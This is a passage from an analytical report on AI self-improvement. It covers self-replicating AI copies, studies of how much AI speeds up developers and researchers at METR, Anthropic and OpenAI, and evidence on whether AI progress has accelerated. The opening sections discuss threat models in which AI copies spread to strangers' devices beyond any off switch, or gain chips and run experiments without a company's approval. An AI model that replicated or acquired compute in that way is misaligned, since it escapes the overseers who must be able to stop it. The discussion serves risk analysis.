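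The post also reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. This resembles recursive gain, since the later copies were better at making copies. But the skill that improved was installing software, and success at that can't rise above 100 percent. The weights stayed the same, and nothing suggests that the notes would help with AI research. A company could also save such notes and give them to its agents without any of them replicating.

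An agent might also change itself before copying, so that each generation differs from the last. The Darwin Gödel Machine already works in roughly this way, with agents that write new features into copies of their own code. Making the copy is trivial. The gains come from good changes and from a benchmark used to choose which changes to keep, and being excellent at self-copying would not give a system either of these.

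### Copies outside anyone's control

Many people who worry about replication fear losing control of AI, and that risk depends heavily on how many copies exist and where they are. A person can stop a misbehaving agent in a data centre by stopping its program, but copies on thousands of strangers' devices have no central off switch, and a few surviving copies could start the spread again. Anthropic's researchers want better security for such devices, but they also want people to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay", as ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes them.

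The danger of self-replication doesn't depend on self-improvement. A worm that never became more capable than today's small models could still do harm for years. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) accordingly lists self-replication and uncontrolled AI research as separate risks, and companies have also addressed replication in their safety rules.

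Copying could matter for growth if the copies gained large computing resources of their own, for example by earning money to rent chips or by taking over a data centre. The system could then run experiments as well as more copies of itself, without a company's approval. If its successors were better at getting chips, this would create a feedback loop much like the one in which a company's revenue pays for its next model.

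The system would still need to be good at AI research, and probably much better than the models that fit on household devices. A frontier model would be a stronger candidate, but *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that its weights are harder to take because the files are very large. Outside its company, it would lose access to private code, training data and records of past experiments. It would also compete with companies that own far more chips. With a tenth as many chips as one of them, it could run about a tenth as many experiments.

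In that case the scarce ability would be acquiring compute, and the experiments have hardly tested it on a scale that would matter for research. Pan and colleagues gave their systems a target on a laboratory server. SOCK excludes purchases, and Anthropic bought the TV boxes and set up the cloud machines itself. RepliBench comes closest to testing this ability, and models did best at obtaining compute, but a model that can rent one machine may still be unable to earn enough to pay for thousands.

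## Effects of AI on the output of developers and researchers

Most AI used in AI research today works alongside people. An engineer hands part of a task to an agent and checks the result. Researchers call the gain in a person's output or speed from using AI "uplift", and it is the least certain figure in estimates of how strong the self-improvement loop is now. In the most careful measurement, from early 2025, AI made people slower.

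### METR's developer trial

Between February and June 2025, METR paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on their own open-source projects. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. This kept developers from choosing AI for the tasks that suit it, which would have mixed up the effect of AI with the choice of task.

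METR (2026) reports that developers in an earlier trial took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI than without it, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers thought that AI had reduced the time they needed by about 20 percent.

The slowdown is weak evidence about current models, because the best models then had time horizons of only an hour or two, and METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) attributes part of the effect to the developers' inexperience with AI. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is more relevant today, because many of the later figures are people's estimates of their own productivity.

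### A follow-up that developers avoided

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 codebases.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

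Taken at face value, the new estimates suggest that AI had gone from slowing the returning developers down to making them about 1.2 times as fast. But both new confidence intervals include zero, and METR calls the data only very weak evidence for the size of the change.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

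Leaving tasks like these out of a trial can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on each of eight tasks and nine hours on each of the other two, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 74, or by 26 percent. If the developer withholds those two tasks from the trial, the measured saving is only 10 percent.

Agents also made it hard to record how long each task took. A developer might spend an hour on one task while an agent works on another, so it's unclear which task the hour belongs to. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

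METR concluded that the second trial probably gives a lower bound on the gain. Its *Progress Report* (2026) reports that newer models cause a material speedup but calls this kind of trial unreliable. Paying participants more and running shorter experiments might make the results more reliable. METR could also randomise people instead of tasks, so that each developer always or never uses AI, but then even more of the keenest users would probably decline to take part.

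### Asking people and reading transcripts

From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, but the median answers were lower, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times.

The two kinds of answer differ because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher works 160 hours in a month and spends 10 of them having AI build ten dashboards, each of which would take 20 hours by hand. AI doesn't affect the other 150 hours. All the work would have taken 350 hours without AI, so the researcher seems to be 2.2 times as fast. But nobody would have spent 200 hours building those dashboards by hand. If all ten are worth 20 hours of ordinary work, the month's output has risen by only 6 percent.

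Even the estimates of value may be too high. Respondents put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although the developers in METR's trial were working more slowly with AI at about that time. The groups and questions were different, so the results don't directly contradict each other. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

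Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and half of the sample regularly used Claude Code, so the respondents may be more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues. The respondents expected a gain of 2.5 times by March 2027.

Time savings can also be estimated from transcripts, without asking users. In January 2026, METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' work with Claude Code. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time the person had spent. The estimated time without AI was about 1.5 to 13 times the time spent, depending on the person. These figures cover only work that people had chosen to give to Claude, and they have the same problem with dashboards as the survey's speed question.

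### Anthropic's records

AI companies can observe their own staff directly, and Anthropic has published the most figures. The output estimate in this table comes from a poll. The last row comes from an Anthropic assessment, which The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
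| Code merged per person, compared with 2021–2024 | 2.5 times in late 2025 | 8 times in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Output compared with having no AI, by staff members' own estimate | | 4 times in March 2026 (median) |
| Share of research and development work led by Claude | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |

The first two measures have since risen further. According to a securities filing covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026), Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Some of the increase may come from a different way of counting. Anthropic had earlier explained that its leaders' estimate of 90 percent or more included scripts and experimental code, while the 80 percent figure covered only code merged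 for production. Daily code per engineer also rose from 8 to over 45 times the 2024 level in one quarter, after rising only from 5.8 to 8 times in the quarter before.

We can't tell from Claude's share of the code alone how much more gets done. If Claude writes 90 percent of the code, the total might have risen tenfold while people write as much as before, or it might be unchanged while people write a tenth as much. The two figures for mid-2026 are also odd together, because if Claude wrote 80 percent of eight times the old volume, the remaining 20 percent would be 1.6 times everything engineers used to write. Engineers say they now mostly direct and review, so much of that remainder is probably the auto-generated code that Anthropic mentions, or code Claude wrote that was not attributed to it in Anthropic's records.

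Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, asking them to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so low-value extra projects should inflate the answers less. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower than the median answer of 4 times. In METR's early trial, developers believed that tasks took about 0.8 times as long with AI, but they actually took 1.19 times as long, so the developers overestimated the speedup by a factor of about 1.5. An error of the same size would reduce the 4 to about 2.7, but there is no particular reason to expect the same error from different people using much better models.

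Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the poll's median answer, taken literally, means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without tiring. That would be an enormous change, and the people who answered the poll probably didn't have this comparison in mind.

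The 26 percent figure measures something closer to research. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Anthropic weights tasks by the human working time they take. The rise in six months is striking, but Claude produced some of the ratings. Even if the work Claude leads took no time, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast, by the formula for partial automation. Any larger gain would have to come from AI's help with the tasks that people still lead.

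### OpenAI and Google

When OpenAI announced its automated research intern in September 2026, it also published data on how its researchers use agents. By mid-August, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices.

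These numbers measure how much AI the company uses, so an agent that spends a day making no progress counts as much as one that solves the problem. OpenAI also has some evidence of useful results. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with failing experiments reported falling attendance, and one stopped holding them. Researchers post fewer questions in a main technical support channel, and OpenAI found no sign that they were asking people elsewhere instead. Agents seem to have taken over much of this troubleshooting.

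High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that agents generated. This is consistent with people still choosing the direction, but text volume is a poor measure of planning, because a choice between two projects can be stated in one sentence and take thousands of lines of code to carry out.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. A second report in November shows that its agents were still short of that goal. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human intervention 46 percent of the time in October, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI notes that researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, so better models may not explain all of the increase.

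The best models have a 50 percent time horizon of about a work week on METR's tasks, so a 46 percent success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks looks low. The rate is low partly because OpenAI's researchers often know things about a project that they don't put in the request. A task also counts as a failure if the agent needs one correction, and in the earlier data more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. A researcher who spends five minutes correcting an agent may still save most of a day.

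Agents' success also varied by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. An average over all tasks would not show which kind of work slows people down.

The Rundown AI also reports that OpenAI's staff complained to the company about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". When OpenAI asked them about a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the main stage of training. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model has contributed ideas, as well as labour, to its successor. But it relies on staff recollections, and "helped" could mean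 anything from suggesting the idea to running the test that prompted it.

OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40 percent. If a team's output is proportional to its size, and the alternative is having no agents, this implies that agents multiply output by about 1.7, since 60 percent of the team with agents would produce as much as the whole team without them. That is well below Anthropic's figure of 4. The trade was hypothetical, but a trade may make people think harder than a question about productivity does.

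Google has published less evidence relevant to research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of Google's new code was AI-generated, citing Alphabet's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025. The figure is nearly a year old and covers a company that writes a great deal of software unrelated to AI research.

### More code without more experiments

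OpenAI's data suggest that a large rise in code has not led to many more experiments, although it should have if code were what limited AI research. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform* on LessWrong, reads the charts in the November report as showing that code per contributor had risen about eightfold while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. In September, OpenAI had reported a record number of experiments per person for August, but its supply of chips had also grown a lot.

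Limited compute is one likely explanation for why the number of experiments stayed flat. Better code could still improve research by making experiments more reliable or informative, which a count of experiments wouldn't show. But the flat count makes it hard to believe that OpenAI's researchers had become eight times as productive.

When AI makes code easier to write, people also write things they wouldn't have bothered with before. Redwood Research published a guess that, for this reason, engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code. One reader objected that developers are responsible for what they merge, so the quality of Anthropic's code would have to have fallen a lot. The reader seems to be confusing two kinds of quality.

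 A change can be correct, readable and still hardly worth making.

The value of AI's work is hard to judge, as one of Anthropic's own examples shows. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Customers presumably benefited, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to the job for four years, so the work was probably worth less than four years of an engineer's time. The fixes also improved a product, which brings in money but doesn't directly advance research.

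Some work, such as deciding what to do next in a research session, has sped up much less than coding. Anthropic looked at 127 moments in research sessions where the researcher's next step was strong, and a Claude judge preferred the models' suggestions over the researcher's only about 20 percent of the time. People therefore still have good reason to make many of these decisions themselves, and faster coding doesn't shorten the time the decisions take.

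### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa nevertheless argues that the eightfold rise at Anthropic implies a substantial gain. He is trying to estimate how much faster researchers without AI would have to do all their tasks to match what they now achieve with it.

In the simplest version of Kwa's model, uplift equals M^β, where M is the rise in code output and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa chose β = 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. With β = 0.3, uplift would be about 1.9.

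This version assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between code and other work. For other values, Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. If AI makes coding g times as fast per hour and the elasticity is σ, then

- uplift U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))
- rise in code output M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Fixing M at 8 determines the rest:

| Elasticity σ | Speedup of coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
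|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift time away from coding, so coding must have become extremely fast for output to rise eightfold. A much smaller speedup is enough if code is a good substitute, because researchers then spend most of their time coding. Kwa considers the first row implausible because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5 percent of their time coding.

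The offsetting is so close partly by coincidence. For elasticities near one, the effect of elasticity on uplift is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M is about 7.4. With the later figure of M = 45, the same equations give an uplift of 3.7 at an elasticity of 0.5, 6.7 at one and 12.2 at two. The method is therefore much less informative with the newer data, even if Anthropic counted the code in the same way.

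Kwa's conclusion depends on his assumption that people use their time well. In his model, if code couldn't replace any other work (an elasticity of zero), code output could at most double, because researchers would stop writing code that the rest of their work couldn't keep up with. Kwa therefore takes the eightfold rise in code output as evidence that code can partly replace other work. The rise could also mean that much of the new code contributes little, but the model can't be used to test this explanation because its assumption rules it out.

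Kwa examines several reasons the estimate could be too high. AI may speed up routine code more than important code, and adjusting for this lowers the range to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. Ten developers in METR's early trial wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much code, which lowers the uplift to around 2. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output per person was only 2.5 times the old level.

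Developers and researchers also use AI to write code that hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. People may also spend more time coding because it has become more fun.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa, including Nate Rush, who thinks he draws too much from a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has closer to 2.5 times as much useful code, and Kwa's formula gives an uplift of only 1.6. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5, not counting AI's help with work other than coding. A speedup of 1.3 times on that other work would raise the simple estimate from 2.8 to 3.2.

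An uplift of 2.5 seems plausible for mid-2026, but anything from about 1.5 to 4 is hard to rule out. AI progress would speed up by less than the uplift, because research needs compute as well as labour. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute held fixed, an uplift of 2.8 makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa's estimate can therefore be consistent with Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), described the company's research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

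It would also leave the feedback loop well below the self-sustaining level. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that reaching that level required productivity to rise more than ninefold between early 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8.

### Measurements that would say more

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics, most of which only the companies can collect. These seven bear most directly on how much of the research AI does and how fast it goes:

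| Metric | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams on research tasks | Whether people still improve the result | Expensive, and people's skill varies |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score, year by year | The pace of progress | Doesn't separate the effects of AI from other causes |
| How researchers spend their time, tracked by software | Which work people have stopped doing | Privacy, and thinking away from a screen |
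| AI's role in major decisions | Whether AI helps to set the direction | Subjective, and staff may understate it |
| Number of researchers on each team | Whether companies need fewer people | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy |
| Share of compute that goes to the company's own agents | How much AI labour the research uses | Cheaper models lower it |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | Larger training runs also raise it |

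The other seven are standard capability tests, staff surveys, lists of what AI may do without approval, and four measures of misbehaviour, errors and oversight. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking several at once because each has different weaknesses. For example, if researchers spent less time coding while experiments and compute efficiency stayed on their old trends, we could conclude that automation had freed people's time without yet speeding up research. OpenAI has begun to publish such data. Its November report covers how researchers allocate their time and how spending on agents compares with labour costs.

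METR also suggests that surveys ask about value instead of speed, and that they question managers or people who study productivity, who may judge more impartially than the users. To measure what AI is worth to people, it suggests asking how much money they would accept to lose access for a month, and then actually removing access for some of them.

Most of these metrics would lag behind events, and they could miss the most important change. According to the formula for partial automation, a small increase in the share of automated work, from 95 to 99 percent, raises the maximum speedup from 20 times to 100 times.

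## Whether AI progress itself has sped up

If AI greatly increases researchers' output, the models they build should be improving faster than before, and more chips or staff shouldn't fully explain the speedup.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because models soon saturate it. A capability index avoids this by combining benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes how to build one for mathematics. The probability that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. A program finds the values of θ, a and b that best fit all the results. The models needn't all take the same tests, provided the tests they take overlap enough.

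In this invented example a is 1, and the cells give the share of questions each model answers correctly:

| Model's ability | Easy benchmark (b = 0) | Medium benchmark (b = 3) | Hard benchmark (b = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 95% | 50% |

On the easy benchmark, the second model scores 45 points higher than the first, and the third scores fewer than 5 points higher than the second. The harder benchmarks show that progress continued after the second model, though the easy one alone would suggest that it had nearly stopped. The index rates the two improvements as equal.

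Epoch sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, but the size of a point is otherwise arbitrary. "Twice as fast" therefore means twice as many points a year, which could be more or less than twice as much useful progress.

### The speed-up that came with reasoning models

Epoch looked for acceleration in four measures: its own Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each series, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, then checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models. This is a stricter test than fitting the whole series, because a flexible curve can match random variation in the data it was fitted to.

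Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. On those three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models. Companies introduced reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, in late 2024. These models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on in training. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

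The use of AI in research probably contributed little to this speed-up. It came when companies began using much more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer, and the best models then had time horizons of about an hour at most. Anyone looking for a later effect of AI on the pace of progress has to avoid counting this speed-up again.

Public scores show only a modest further speed-up. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record and above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call this "just one data point". The top score on the index rose by about 18 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025), and by about 19 a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2. Other end points would give different rates, because each score is uncertain by a few points. For example, Epoch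 now puts GPT-6 Astra at 169, while Lee's earlier breakdown gave it 166.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence of a larger speed-up comes from inside one company, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The scores covered released and unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models themselves (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

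METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. It includes internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. METR compared growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

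| Calculation | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

At 1.9 times the old pace, one year brings as much progress as nearly two years did before. The earlier period already includes Anthropic's first reasoning models, so the switch to reasoning models can't easily explain the whole speedup.

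This result depends heavily on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise constant pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. Adding the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the recent rise is a correction and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the combined series a poorer guide to Anthropic's real progress.

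A company that is catching up also improves faster than the field as a whole. Suppose the best models gain 15 points a year, and a company that starts the year 5 points behind ends it level with them. The company has gained 20 points, a third more than the leaders, although the leaders haven't sped up. So 1.4 may be the better estimate for whether AI in general is progressing faster, while 1.9 is more relevant to whether Anthropic's own research has sped up.

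### Ruling out faster growth in training compute

Anthropic's training compute has been growing for years, and that growth already contributed to the earlier pace of progress. It can explain faster progress only if compute growth has sped up. METR reviewed Anthropic's training compute figures and is confident that the growth has not sped up.

Training compute would have to grow far faster than usual to explain the whole speed-up. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, the industry's training compute grows nearly fourfold a year and its effective compute about 11-fold. If the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, a pace 1.9 times as fast requires effective compute to grow about 100-fold a year. If algorithms still improved threefold, training compute would have to grow 33-fold in a year, which METR would be very unlikely to have missed.

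Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. So there was no general surge in chip supply that would explain a surge in AI progress, although one company can still increase its share of the chips.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered whether the jump at Mythos Preview was a fluke, a case of catching up, or the result of an unusually large training run. An especially large model can bring progress forward, so the pace looks fast for a few months and slow afterwards. METR's data extend about half a year past the announcement of Mythos Preview, so a large training run is a weaker explanation than it was in the spring, but it could still account for part of the rise.

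More staff is also an unlikely cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says the human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Ruling out training compute as an explanation doesn't show that AI is responsible for the remaining acceleration, because better ideas from people could also speed up progress.

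METR thinks such other factors probably played a part in late 2025. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved in Mythos Preview and credited the gains it could identify to human research. The 80 percent refers to the pace in autumn 2026, when the models were much better, so AI's average share over the year was probably lower.

Taken at face value, the figures are easy to combine. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace is 0.9 above it. AI's share is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. The next table repeats this for other estimates, including a lower share for AI:

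| Overall pace | AI alone, with 80% of the rise | AI alone, with 44% of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 2.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.8 times |

The 44 percent figure comes from *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026). METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but experiments also use compute. If AI makes researchers three times as productive, it makes sense for a company to also give them more chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli assumes that compute for experiments rises in proportion to productivity. Under that assumption, Greenblatt's formula, which Kwa also uses, gives labour 55 percent of the credit and compute 45 percent. AI's part of METR's 80 percent is then 44 percentage points, and compute accounts for the other 36.

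The assumption about compute is the weak point. If chips become more expensive as a company buys more, it will add fewer of them, and AI deserves more of the credit. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80 percent only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Anthropic had the money to expand, since its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year by Todd's figures. One researcher METR interviewed described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

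METR and Tadepalli could both be right, because they may be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, then it would have bought fewer without AI, and in that sense AI caused the whole gain. But Tadepalli's division is more useful for judging whether the loop could sustain itself on a fixed supply of chips, which it couldn't if it needed more at every turn.

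These figures can also help check the estimates of uplift. Cotra reasons that AI has to speed up researchers far more than it speeds up progress, because algorithms are only one source of progress and labour is only one input to improving them. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, doubling the rate of algorithmic improvement takes four times the labour. She estimates that doubling the overall rate of progress would have required an uplift of roughly four to nine times at first and perhaps ten times by now. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelve times with internal models.

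Kwa's estimate for mid-2026 was about 2.5. On Cotra's assumptions and the industry growth rates above, that would make overall progress 1.3 times as fast, well short of 1.7. But overall progress would be 1.7 times as fast if Anthropic's researchers were 2.6 times as productive and also had 2.6 times the experiment compute they would otherwise have had, because algorithms would then improve 2.6 times as fast. So if Tadepalli is right about the chips, METR's estimate of the pace doesn't require a tenfold uplift.

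### A faster pace or a pace that keeps rising

A doubled pace over one year is an average, and very different histories could produce it. Suppose an index that used to rise by 15 points a year rose by 30 in the year from October 2025. It might have jumped 15 points once, after three months, and otherwise risen at the old pace. The pace might have doubled at the start and stayed there, or it might have climbed steadily from 15 points a year to 45.

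| Months since October 2025 | Points gained: one jump | Points gained: doubled, steady pace | Points gained: rising pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22.5 | 15 | 11.3 |
| 12 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 18 | 37.5 | 45 | 56.3 |
| 24 | 45 | 60 | 90 |

Progress is still accelerating at the end of the year only in the last case. The steady and rising paths differ by at most 4 points during that year, only slightly more than the gap between the two published scores for Astra. After two years, they are 30 points apart.

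Suppose the company tests eight models a year, and the scores scatter around the true path with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one year of data, a standard test for curvature would detect the rising pace less than a third of the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting it would require about a year and a half of data, or waiting until spring 2027. If the pace were climbing half as quickly, the same chance of detection would require about two years of data.

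Anthropic's early figures show that a short series can be misleading. In April 2026, the company estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. The next model, Opus 4.7, returned to the earlier trend. Even with three years of data, Epoch could not determine the shape of the trend, because several kinds of rising curve predicted nearly as well as its pair of straight lines.

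A faster but steady pace would still be evidence of a feedback loop. In the growth models described earlier, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a single lasting productivity gain speeds up research only temporarily. Cotra concludes that AI's help must keep growing to maintain the faster pace. If it grows faster than that, the pace will rise, and she calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One year of scores isn't enough to tell which of these is happening. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis as well.

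### Well-specified tasks and hidden evidence

AECI consists of benchmarks with clear answers. METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks and considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain. Epoch has the same doubt about the earlier acceleration, which it found in programming and mathematics, where most tasks are verifiable. An index made of such benchmarks could rise twice as fast even if research judgement improved no faster than before.

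METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Researchers told METR of "signs of life", or hints that such contributions could come soon. If AI already accounts for most of the speed-up, it does so mainly by helping people with their work.

Companies can also tune models to the benchmarks they watch. A constant amount of tuning from year to year raises every score but does not change the rate of improvement, so tuning would have to be increasing to produce a false acceleration. METR suggests that Anthropic tunes less than its rivals, but this only partly answers the objection, because Anthropic could still be tuning more than it used to. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes differences between the newest models harder to measure.

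The redactions are the most serious limitation. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this protected information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

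METR's conduct gives some reason to trust its judgement. It openly criticised the redactions, while noting that it could lose access to companies in future by doing so. The result also seems to have surprised its staff. According to Mowshowitz, they had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were probably not trying to confirm one. But METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were significantly uncertain too. Another team with the same access might arrive at a share well below 80 percent.

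## Expert surveys, position papers and company safety thresholds

Much of the best evidence about AI research is private, and people who have seen it disagree about what it means. Expert opinion can partly substitute for that evidence if the experts know things the public doesn't, or if their earlier predictions came true. It adds much less if they all reason from the same published charts.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

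*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, including five doctoral students, and the remaining five came from other companies and nonprofits.

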